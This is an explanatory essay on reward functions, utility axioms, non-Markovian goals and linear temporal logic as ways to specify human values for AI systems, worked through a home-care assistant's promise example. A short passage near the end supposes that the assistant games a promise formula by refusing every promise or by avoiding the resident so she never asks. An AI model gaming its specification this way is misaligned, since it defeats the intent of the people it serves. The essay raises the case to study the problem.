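# Temporal logics, reward machines and vector or interval utilities as representations of human values for AI systems

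## What a single reward or utility number assumes

Researchers propose temporal logics, reward machines, and vector- or interval-valued utilities as formal ways to specify what an AI system should aim at. The usual alternative is to give the system a single number to maximize. This number is called a reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, and a utility in economics and decision theory. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, adopted both concepts.

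In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 and judged that 87% used utility maximisation, openly or implicitly. In 82%, people's preferences stood in for their values, and 79% never defined values. They built the sample from citations to four well-known works, most of them on learning from human feedback, a technique that includes reward maximisation. A wider sample would probably give a lower figure for utility maximisation.

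Take a home-care assistant, an AI system that looks after an elderly resident. It has made a promise: in the morning it told the resident that it would ring her daughter before a deadline, say five o'clock. Three propositions, statements that are true or false at each step, cover what matters here:

- *p*, the assistant makes the promise;
- *c*, it makes the call;
- *d*, the deadline has passed.

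*p* is true only at the step of the promise, *c* is true only at the step of the call, and *d* is true from five o'clock on. The assistant keeps its word if, whenever *p* is true, *c* becomes true afterward and before *d* does.

It also has to choose a care plan, and each plan has a pair of scores (independence, safety). Plan I (8,3) lets the resident cook and go out alone. Plan S (3,8) keeps her at home under supervision. Plans I+ (9,3) and S+ (3,9) are slightly improved versions of I and S. Anyone who cares about both values will take I+ over I and S+ over S. It is much less clear how the independence plans compare with the safety plans.

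### States, rewards and returns

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, including the time, where the resident is and whether the phone line is free. The assistant picks an *action* and the world moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. The standard framework, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy*, π, is the assistant's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *trajectory*, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), is the full sequence of states and actions.

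At each step the assistant receives a reward, which OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching text, writes as

r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Nothing before the latest state and action enters the formula, and that makes it a *Markov reward*. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted:

G(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and, under reasonable conditions, keeps an endless sum finite. If a task stops after a fixed number of steps, the rewards can be added without discounting. In both cases, the best policy has the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities.

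The choice of γ strongly affects how much weight an agent gives to keeping a promise. Stanford's *0. RL Basics* gives the rule of thumb that an agent looks roughly 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, which is about 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If the care assistant acts once a minute and makes its promise at nine in the morning, the deadline is 480 steps away. At nine o'clock, the penalty for missing the call is therefore multiplied by 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or about 0.008.

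Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is the claim that maximising expected cumulative reward covers everything people mean by goals and purposes.

### Utilities and the four axioms

Utility theory starts from the other end, with a person's preferences, and works out when a number can stand for them. A ranking of certain outcomes does not go far enough. Someone who ranks x above y and y above z has not yet told us whether she would take y for sure over an even chance of x or z. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in the 1940s, therefore worked with *lotteries*, in which each outcome has a probability. Write A ≿ B for "A is at least as good as B", and qA + (1−q)B for a lottery that yields A with probability q and B otherwise. The axioms are these, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues state them in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022):

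- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both, in which case the person is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- *Independence*: A ≿ B exactly when qA + (1−q)C ≿ qB + (1−q)C, for any third lottery C and any q strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if A ≿ B ≿ C, then for some probability q the person is indifferent between B and qA + (1−q)C.

Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≿ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit.

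The proof builds the numbers one at a time. Suppose the resident ranks care plan I+ first and S last, so we set u(I+) = 1 and u(S) = 0. By continuity, she would regard some gamble between I+ and S as exactly as good as plan I. If that gamble gives I+ a 70% chance, then u(I) = 0.7. If the gamble she regards as equal to S+ gives I+ a 40% chance, then u(S+) = 0.4, and an even chance of I or S+ is worth 0.55. The method requires her to answer at every step, including the first, where she has to rank I+ above S+.

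### Adding up and ranking

A reward function rests on two separate assumptions: that the value of a trajectory adds up step by step, and that any two options can be ranked. A utility function over whole trajectories requires only the second.

To see what adding up rules out, suppose the assistant's state does not record what it said in the morning, and suppose the only bad day is one with a broken promise. The four possible days then have these values:

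| | Rings at four o'clock | Does not ring |
|---|---|---|
| Promised in the morning | 0 | −1 |
| Did not promise | 0 | 0 |

A Markov reward assigns one number each to promising, not promising, ringing and not ringing. The number for ringing cannot depend on whether the assistant promised that morning, because the state at four o'clock is the same either way. The returns of the top-left and bottom-right days together include each of the four numbers once, and so do the returns of the other two days. The two totals must therefore be equal, whatever the numbers and the discount factor, but in the table they are 0 and −1. A designer could get the assistant to keep its promise by rewarding every afternoon call, but it would then also ring the daughter on days when it had promised nothing.

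Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, locate the trouble exactly. They apply the four axioms to whole trajectories, which takes no further assumption and leaves each trajectory with a utility of its own. To get anything like a reward they have to add an axiom, *memorylessness*: if two pasts end in the same state, preferences over what comes next are the same after both. Utility then takes the form

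u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)·u(τ),

where t is a single transition (a state, an action and the next state), τ is the rest of the trajectory, r is a reward and m a positive multiplier on everything that follows. A stronger axiom, *additivity*, fixes every m at 1 and leaves the plain sum. Bowling and colleagues have a related axiom that makes the multiplier a discount factor between 0 and 1. The care assistant already fails at memorylessness. After a promise, ringing is better than not ringing; without one it makes no difference.

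This is rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, since the function that gives −1 to trajectories with a broken promise and 0 to all others is a valid utility function. Bowling and colleagues point out that a designer can also divide this utility into rewards for each step, by setting each reward to the change in utility that the step brings, u(history with the new step) − u(history so far). But computing this reward generally takes complete memory of the history, which a bounded agent or observer may not have.

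Utilities over trajectories have other drawbacks, and the debate over representations is largely about them. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ trajectories, a little over a million, and an unstructured utility function needs a number for each. A reward function for the same problem, with one state per step, needs only 40 numbers. The best policy may also depend on the whole past, whereas under memorylessness the current state is enough.

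Such a function is also hard to learn from behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that she prefers apples, but a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to any other fits the data just as well. Without limits on the form of the function, no amount of watching her will distinguish the two explanations. This identifiability problem also exists for Markov rewards, but it is worse without the Markov assumption.

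Many utility functions are also too hard to maximise, and some are too hard even to evaluate. For example, someone might value a road network according to whether it allows a round trip through every town below a certain cost. Checking whether a network satisfies this preference means solving a version of the travelling salesperson problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that because people have limited resources for thinking, a function that nobody could compute is a less plausible model of what somebody wants.

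This extra freedom doesn't help with the care plans. However elaborate u is, u(I+) and u(S+) are two real numbers, so one is larger or they are equal. No utility function, over trajectories or anything else, can represent the preferences of a resident who prefers neither plan but is not indifferent between them (a *preferential gap*). Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference, and note that alternative sets of axioms leave out completeness.

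*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that a goal these functions cannot express must violate one of the axioms behind them, so either the goal or the axiom is unreasonable. The promise is an easy case because few people would give up promise-keeping to save the memorylessness axiom, but completeness has far more serious defenders.

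### The case for richer representations

Temporal logics, reward machines, and vector or interval utilities come from separate literatures, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose them together as part of a wider critique of what they call the *preferentist* approach to alignment. This approach holds that preferences represent human values adequately, that rationality means maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that AI systems should therefore aim to satisfy human preferences.

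Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to reward functions on both of the assumptions above. They argue that a reward function cannot easily capture a wish to keep a promise, or the value a person puts on her life making sense as a story, unless someone has already built the relevant history into the state. A scalar reward also cannot represent values that lack a common scale. Their example is a person who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedoms. Utility functions over trajectories solve the first problem but not the second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

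The qualification "unless someone has already built the relevant history into the state" is an important one. Suppose the care assistant's state includes one extra bit, which is on while a promise is outstanding and off once the assistant has rung. A penalty of −1 when the deadline passes with the bit on is then an ordinary Markov reward. The objection about history is therefore less about what rewards can express in principle than about who works out which bits to add, and how. The objection from incommensurable values is different, because adding bits doesn't supply a missing ranking.

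*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that a utility function also leaves out how a person's values depend on one another. It can represent that Miriam values being vaccinated and not having the flu, but not that she values the first *because of* the second. Without that link, an AI system cannot predict what she would want in situations nobody has yet observed. De Font-Reaulx proposes representing the things a person values as a causal network. He does not argue that values are incommensurable, however, and holds that the brain computes expected value in a basic currency of subjective value. If he is right, much of what looks like conflict between separate values occurs on a single scale with a complicated structure on top, and a vector of scores would preserve the apparent separation instead of that structure.

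Zhi-Xuan and colleagues require any replacement for reward and utility functions to be compact, because a more expressive representation is not always better. The most expressive one would be a list of comparisons between complete histories of the universe, with gaps wherever a person has no preference. It would leave nothing out, but it would be far too large to use and would give almost no guidance in a situation that was not on the list. Reward and utility functions are useful in practice because engineers make them compact.

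Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest temporal logics and reward machines for representing goals that extend over time. For plural values, they suggest vector-valued rewards, interval-valued utilities and conditional preference networks, which are graphs of statements such as "if it is raining, I would rather stay in". They cover all of these in one paragraph and admit that the formalisms have limitations too. They describe their arguments, published in the philosophy journal *Philosophical Studies*, as deliberately brief and meant to set a research agenda, not to prove any one thesis. So the paper is good evidence that single numbers leave something out, but it only briefly suggests what should replace them.

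Keeping the representation compact seems easy in the care assistant example. The assistant has to remember one fact for the promise and store two numbers instead of one for each care plan. Deciding what it should do when one plan is better on the first number and another is better on the second is harder.

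## Goals that no Markov reward can express

In his 2004 statement of the reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues quote, Richard Sutton wrote that goals can be "well thought of" as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum ...", where the signal is the reward. Later researchers replaced the loose phrase "well thought of" with exact conditions and looked for goals that don't meet them. Only some of the failures they found disappear once the agent has a memory.

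### What counts as a task

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward she uses to convey it to a learning agent. They consider environments with finitely many states and actions, and policies that pick one definite action in each state. A task can then take any of three forms:

- *A set of acceptable policies.* The designer lists the policies she would be happy with. A reward expresses the list if every policy on it has the highest possible expected return and every other policy has less. Under a looser standard, the listed policies may differ in return as long as each beats every unlisted one.
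- *An ordering of policies.* The designer ranks policies against each other, perhaps leaving some pairs unranked, and the expected returns must agree with every ranking she gave.
- *An ordering of trajectories.* She ranks whole sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, and the returns of those sequences must agree.

For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

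### A different action in each state

The central counterexample has two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. The designer wants the agent to take a different action in each state but doesn't mind which action it takes in which state. If 12 denotes the policy that takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, then policies 12 and 21 are acceptable, and 11 and 22 are not. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or".

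Suppose the agent starts on the left, moves to the right whatever it does, acts once more and stops. Let L₁ and L₂ be the rewards for the two actions on the left, and R₁ and R₂ the rewards on the right. The four returns are:

V(12) = L₁ + γR₂  V(21) = L₂ + γR₁

V(11) = L₁ + γR₁  V(22) = L₂ + γR₂

Both rows contain the same four terms, so V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22). If a reward makes 12 and 21 both optimal, with return V\*, the returns of 11 and 22 also add up to 2V\*. Neither can exceed V\*, so each must equal it. Any reward that makes "a different action in each state" optimal therefore makes "the same action in both" optimal too. No reward can meet the looser standard either, because if 12 and 21 each had a higher return than both 11 and 22, the two sums could not be equal.

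Abel and colleagues show that the problem remains under any discount factor and any transitions between the states. A Markov reward cannot make the best action in one state depend on which of two equally good actions the agent takes in the other. Ordinary instructions often require this dependence. Someone might tell the care assistant to leave the keys in either the hall or the kitchen, but always in the same place. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

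The same problem prevents a Markov reward from expressing the promise to ring the daughter, because not ringing earns the same reward whether or not the assistant promised to ring. Of the four possible days, only the one with the broken promise is unacceptable, but any Markov reward that makes the other three optimal makes that one optimal too.

Here a reward that subtracts 1 for making a promise and 1 for not ringing, with no discounting, meets the looser standard. A broken promise scores −2, a kept promise −1, and a day with neither promise nor call also −1. Every acceptable day scores higher than the unacceptable one, but the highest score, 0, oddly goes to a day when the assistant rings without having promised to.

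To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, using small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward that could express them, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore arise even when nobody constructs them deliberately. But the sets were drawn at random, not from goals that people hold, so the experiment doesn't measure what share of human goals is affected.

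Abel and colleagues also show how to check whether a Markov reward can express a given task. Each requirement on the returns is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, so a linear program can find a suitable reward or establish that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. But the designer has to know the environment. A task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them.

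### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories and ask what those preferences must be like. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already give every history a utility. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from one transition to the next, represents the preferences if and only if they also satisfy a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Put the same step t in front of two possible futures, A and B. The axiom allows this to shrink the difference in value between them, or leave it alone, but nothing else:

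u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

The formal axiom is about preferences, so it compares lotteries instead of utilities. Suppose γ = 1, t is an hour's wait, A is a visit from the daughter and B is a film. One lottery gives the resident an even chance of "wait, then visit" or "film now". The other gives her an even chance of "wait, then film" or "visit now". The axiom requires her to be indifferent between them, because each contains one wait, one visit and one film, and they differ only in which treat is delayed. When γ is below 1, the delayed treat in each lottery gets a larger probability than the immediate one to make up for the delay.

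The promise example violates this axiom for every value of γ, for the same reason that it violates memorylessness. Without a promise, ringing and not ringing have the same value, and no multiplier can turn that zero difference into the nonzero difference that exists after a promise. In the two-state example, action 2 on the right is better if action 1 is chosen on the left, but worse if action 2 is chosen there. Nonnegative multipliers cannot make the same difference positive in one case and negative in the other.

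Another counterexample from Abel and colleagues is much less worrying. The designer accepts only policy 21, in an environment where an agent that takes action 2 on the left never reaches the right. No reward can rank 21 above 22, because both policies take action 2 on the left and so behave identically. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that preferences between policies depend only on the histories the policies produce. This seems a fair assumption, since the designer would never see a difference.

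### Several objectives, risk and possibility

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask which familiar kinds of goal Markov rewards cannot express. They count a goal as expressible only if some Markov reward ranks all policies correctly. Requiring the reward only to make one chosen policy optimal would make the question trivial, because such a reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. Their conclusion that Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks they study depends on this demanding requirement.

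Some tasks combine several rewards by a rule. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies the same way only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes giving one objective strict priority over another, maximising the lowest-scoring objective, maximising the number of objectives that reach a threshold, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

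The care plans show why. Suppose the resident judges a policy by the lower of its two expected scores. Plan I (8,3) and plan S (3,8) both get 3. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives expected scores of (5.5,5.5), so the coin toss gets 5.5 and beats both plans. Under any single reward, the coin toss's expected return is halfway between those of the two plans, so it can never beat both.

Markov rewards also can't express some attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a concave function to the total, so that each further unit adds less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a function for every conceivable trajectory. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories alike, the return of one is the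 return of the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The concave function doesn't have that form. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already collected, which a Markov reward doesn't take into account. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one route leads to each state, so the state reveals the past.

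Skalse and Abate also discuss *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". A similar rule for the care assistant would be never to leave the resident where she could not reach a phone. In a known environment, the designer can work out which states break the rule and penalise them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in every environment, unless the modal condition makes no real difference. They regard listing the bad states by hand as laborious and against the spirit of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in unfamiliar environments. This would matter less to a designer with a good model of the home. Linear temporal logic can't express modal tasks either, because its formulas describe only what actually happens. The related computation tree logic can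 express many of them.

### Objectives that discount at different rates

A weighted sum combines objectives consistently only when they share a discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proves from a set of plausible axioms that no Markov reward can combine objectives consistently when their discount factors may differ.

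His example is an agent that discounts work by 0.9 per step and play by 0.5. Suppose that at each step it can either work, for a reward of 1, or play, for a reward of 3. Seen from the start, the options are worth:

| Step | Work | Play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The best plan is to play for two steps and work from then on, because after t steps the weight of work relative to play has grown by a factor of (0.9/0.5)ᵗ = 1.8ᵗ. But if the agent compares 1 for work with 3 for play afresh at step 2 and every later step, it keeps playing and never starts the work it planned. To follow the plan, it has to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step, so the right trade-off depends on how long ago the plan began.

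Pitis's solution adds only one parameter per objective, so it needs far less memory than storing the full history. When the discount factors are fixed, as they are here, a count of elapsed steps is enough.

It is less clear that anyone should want the resulting behaviour. After ten steps, work counts about 357 times as much relative to play as it did at the start. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) describes Pitis's result in terms of several stakeholders, each with their own discount factor. If one person wanted work and a less patient person wanted play, the consistent agent would end up serving the patient one almost exclusively. An agent that went back to the original weights at every step would always play, so the patient person would get nothing. The proof does not establish which outcome is worse.

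### Putting history into the state

Defenders of Markov rewards can reply that these examples use badly chosen states. If the state in the two-state problem also records the agent's action on the left, a Markov reward can express the goal by giving 1 whenever the action on the right differs from the recorded one. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and co-authors resolved the counterexample in 2022 by constructing a new state. The care assistant example can be fixed in the same way, by adding a bit that records whether a promise is outstanding. If the state contains the entire history, any utility function over trajectories can be written as a Markov reward.

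The reply is therefore correct for every goal that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and practical when a short summary of the past is enough. Klassen and colleagues mention a diner who wants dessert after the main course, which requires remembering one bit. They also describe an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends and must keep a running tally for each friend as it tries to give them all their favourite food often enough. An agent with a concave utility over total reward must keep track of the total so far.

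The number of histories an agent must track grows quickly when they have no short summary. With S states and A actions, there can be as many as (SA)ᴴ histories of H steps, and Abel and colleagues give this growth as one of their reasons for concentrating on Markov rewards. Even with one bit per promise, tracking ten independent promises turns each original state into 1,024 states, and an agent that learns about each state separately has to learn about all of them.

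The agent also has to be able to see the extra information. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does and bases rewards on those observations. But if only the designer's log records promises, and the assistant acts only on what it currently observes, it will follow the same rule in the afternoon whether or not it has promised anything.

A designer could instead leave out the memory and accept an approximate reward. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli fit Markov rewards to utilities over trajectories and bound the resulting loss. For a single utility, the loss is at most 2√η, where η is the sum of the squared errors over all trajectories. In the promise example, where a broken promise is worth 0 and the other three days are worth 1, the best fit is off by 1/4 on each day. η is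 then 1/4 and the bound is 1, the entire range of the utility, so the bound rules out no possible loss. The fitted reward also gives its highest score to promising nothing and ringing anyway.

The most important weakness of this reply is that somebody still has to decide what the state should record. Abel and colleagues assume that the designer is given the states and actions, but in practice whoever chooses the states must know in advance which past events will matter. Should the promise bit switch off if the assistant reaches the daughter's voicemail, if she tells it not to bother, or if another carer rings her first? These questions are about what keeping a promise means. Once the bit exists, the reward is trivial, so someone who checks only the reward function will miss the difficult judgments. Temporal logics and reward machines are attempts to write those judgments down where people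 can inspect them.

Adding memory to the state doesn't fix some of the other failures. A resident who judges each policy by the lower of its expected scores ranks plans I and S equally but prefers a coin toss between them. This violates the independence axiom, so no utility function over trajectories can represent her preferences, however much the state records. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one expected reward subject to a limit on another can violate both independence and continuity. A modal task requires information about what could have happened, which even a complete record of what did happen doesn't provide.

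In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the reward hypothesis as the third dogma, although they concede that it hardly deserves the name. They want researchers to abandon the other two dogmas but are more cautious about this one. They argue that anyone who writes a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask each time whether that is appropriate. Completeness excludes values that may be impossible to compare, such as happiness and justice, and independence excludes some common attitudes to risk. Abel and his colleagues would keep reward as one language for goals and stay open to others, including logical ones.

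Bowling and colleagues settled which axioms a Markov reward requires, but not whether human goals satisfy them. In 2025, Drago and colleagues still described the reward hypothesis as unresolved. They drop the completeness axiom because people comparing trajectories often cannot rank them.

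## Linear temporal logic as a language for goals and norms

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators, such as "always" and "until", to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "not". A designer can use it to write the promise to ring the daughter as one formula. A standard procedure then works out what the assistant has to remember in order to keep the promise.

Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. A programmer might want to state that two processes never write to the same file at the same time, or that every request eventually gets an answer. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove applied temporal logic to Markov decision processes. They argued that people often want to reward behaviour over time rather than single states. Their method attaches rewards to temporal formulas, then builds an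 equivalent process with an ordinary Markov reward. The formulas describe the past, so the agent earns the reward at any step where the formula is true of the history so far. According to *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026), most current work on logical rewards uses a later version of LTL for finite sequences.

### The operators

An LTL formula describes a *trace*, which lists the propositions that are true at each step. The labelling function produces the trace by deciding which propositions are true, based on what happens in the environment. Suppose the care assistant's day has only four steps, at nine, noon, four and five. If it makes its promise at nine and rings at four, the trace is {p}, {}, {c}, {d}.

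Every proposition is a formula. If φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∧ ψ ("φ and ψ"), X φ and φ U ψ. The remaining operators are abbreviations, including φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ"). De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define when a formula is true at step i of a trace whose last step is n:

- X φ (*next*): i is not the last step, and φ is true at step i+1.
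- φ U ψ (*until*): ψ is true at some step j between i and n, and φ is true at every step from i up to, but not including, j.
- F φ (*eventually*): φ is true at some step from i to n. This is short for "true U φ".
- G φ (*always*): φ is true at every step from i to n. This is short for ¬F¬φ.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. On the trace above, F c is true at nine because the assistant rings at four. G ¬d is false because the deadline passes at five. X c is false at nine and true at noon, and ¬d U c is true at nine.

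"Until" is stricter here than in everyday English, because φ U ψ is false if ψ never happens. The *weak until*, φ W ψ, is also true if φ holds to the end.

Pnueli's original LTL uses infinite traces, which have no last step, and this changes what some formulas mean. Let v be true at exactly the steps where the assistant checks on the resident. On an infinite trace, G F v means that the assistant checks on her infinitely often. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, it means only that v is true at the last step, so one visit just before shutdown is enough.

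De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, give a formula that only infinite traces can satisfy. In the care home example, it would require that a nurse visits at least once, that the daughter visits at some point after every nurse's visit, that a nurse visits at some point after every visit by the daughter, and that the two never visit at the same time. A finite trace cannot satisfy this because no visit follows the last one. They also checked 18 common patterns from Declare, a language for describing business processes. Seventeen keep their meaning when the finite trace is extended forever with empty steps. The other is meant to forbid a task from immediately following another, but on a finite trace it also forbids the earlier task at the last step. The promise formula means the same on both kinds of trace.

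### The promise as a formula

The promise is

G(p → (¬d U c)).

In words: at every step, if the assistant makes the promise, then the deadline does not pass before it rings. On three possible days the formula comes out as follows:

| Day | Nine | Noon | Four | Five | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise kept | p | | c | d | true |
| Promise broken | p | | | d | false |
| No promise | | | | d | true |

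An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so on the first two days only nine o'clock matters. On the first day c is true at four and d is false at nine and noon, which makes ¬d U c true. On the second day c is never true, so ¬d U c is false. On the third day p is never true, so the implication is true at every step, whatever the assistant does about the phone.

"Until" requires d to be false only before the call, so a call at exactly five, the first step at which d is true, still counts. To exclude it, the designer would write ¬d U (c ∧ ¬d).

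The formula is also true on a day when the assistant rings without having promised to. It therefore treats all three acceptable days alike, which no Markov reward on the original states can do.

On the third day the formula holds only because the assistant made no promise, which logicians call *vacuous satisfaction*. This verdict is reasonable, since the assistant broke no promise, but it affects which policy is best when an agent maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. If the phone line fails on 5% of afternoons, an assistant that promises can satisfy the formula with probability 0.95 at most, while one that never promises satisfies it for certain. Given this formula alone, the best policy is to refuse every request for a promise.

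A designer can add a duty to promise when the resident asks, G(r → F p), where r is true when she asks. The assistant then does best if she never asks, which it might bring about by staying out of earshot. Dropping the condition and requiring F p would force it to make promises even on days when nobody wants one. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that work on machine ethics has neglected the spirit of a norm, which a rigid interpretation often misses. An assistant that avoids breaking promises by never making any is a good example.

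Vacuity is also a problem for systems that learn norms by observing people, because a formula that almost any behaviour satisfies will fit whatever those people do. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) therefore scores a candidate norm by how much better the observed behaviour satisfies it than random behaviour would.

### From formula to automaton

A finite automaton reads a trace one step at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. De Giacomo and colleagues give an algorithm that turns any finite-trace formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. Each state is a list of formulas that the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. For the promise, the algorithm needs two rules:

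- G φ is true now if φ is true now and G φ is true at the next step, if there is a next step.
- φ U ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next step, which has to exist.

Write Φ for the whole promise formula. The resulting automaton has three states:

- *Clear*. Only Φ is on the list. The automaton starts here and stays here at any step without a promise. A promise before the deadline moves it to Outstanding. A promise after the deadline moves it straight to Broken, unless the call comes at the same step.
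- *Outstanding*. The list now also contains ¬d U c. A call moves the automaton back to Clear. If d becomes true without a call, it moves to Broken. If neither happens, it stays where it is.
- *Broken*. Nothing that happens later can make Φ true, so the automaton never leaves.

The automaton accepts a trace that ends in Clear. When the assistant keeps its promise, the states after each step are Outstanding, Outstanding, Clear, Clear. When it breaks the promise, they are Outstanding, Outstanding, Outstanding, Broken. On the day without a promise, the automaton stays in Clear. A day that ends in Outstanding also fails, so if someone switches the system off at noon, the promise counts as broken under the formula.

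Whether the automaton is in Clear or Outstanding is the extra bit that a designer would otherwise have to add to the state by hand. Here the algorithm derives it from the rule she writes. Pairing each state of the environment with a state of the automaton produces a larger decision process, the *product*, in which a reward for satisfying the formula is Markov. A later section explains how agents learn in it.

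The number of automaton states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and making the automaton deterministic, so that each step leads to exactly one next state, may require a second exponential increase. Some automata also have no corresponding formula. De Giacomo and Vardi note that finite-trace LTL cannot express that a trace has an even number of steps, which an automaton with two states can check. They propose an extension with regular expressions that closes this gap without changing the complexity class of checking whether a formula is satisfiable.

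### Templates for common norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow norms that suit their social role, such as the role of an assistant, instead of simply satisfying preferences. Many such norms fit a few patterns:

| Norm | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | G ¬a | Never lock the resident in (a). |
| Obligation with a deadline | G(p → (¬d U c)) | After promising (p), ring (c) before five (d). |
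| Obligation within n steps | G(a → (b ∨ X b ∨ … ∨ Xⁿ b)) | After an alarm (a), respond (b) within n steps. |
| Order of tasks | ¬b W a | Give no medicine (b) before checking the dose (a). |
| Repair after a violation | G(p → ((¬d U c) ∨ F(d ∧ s))) | Ring in time, or say sorry (s) after the deadline. |

Here ∨ means "or" and Xⁿ means n "next" operators in a row.

Deadlines are important because "eventually" alone is a weak requirement. On an infinite trace, no finite stretch of behaviour can violate F c, since the call might still come. A missed deadline, by contrast, produces what *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) calls a *bad prefix*, a finite beginning that violates the requirement however the trace continues.

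The step-counting version comes from PDDL 3.0, a standard language for planning problems. If each step is a minute and the assistant makes its promise at nine, the formula for a five o'clock deadline joins 481 alternatives with "or". Using the proposition d avoids this because the labelling function handles the time. The order template needs the weak until because, with U, the assistant would have to check a dose even on days when it gives no medicine.

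Once the assistant has missed the deadline, the plain promise formula is false whatever happens next, so it gives the assistant no reason to ring late or apologise. The repair template does give it a reason, but oddly counts as equally satisfied whether the assistant keeps the promise or breaks it and apologises.

### Norms compared with learned rewards

Kasenberg and colleagues used a caregiving robot to compare norms in LTL with rewards inferred from behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning. The robot should give care if and only if the person's last signal was consent. At each step the person gives or withdraws consent, each with probability 0.1, and the robot's state records only the current signal and whether it has just given care. In each of 500 trials, an agent that followed the norm supplied 30 demonstrations of 30 steps, and a standard algorithm inferred a reward from them. The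 resulting policy took the wrong action in 30% to 70% of steps in every trial.

The failure follows from the set-up, because most steps have no signal and the current state doesn't show what the last signal was. A designer could add the last signal to the state, as with the promise bit. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that this doesn't help a system learning an unknown norm, because knowing which parts of the past to record would be nearly the same as knowing the norm. This seems right for learning, but the problem is much smaller for a designer who already knows the norm. Kasenberg and colleagues also concede that their own method needs someone to supply suitable propositions.

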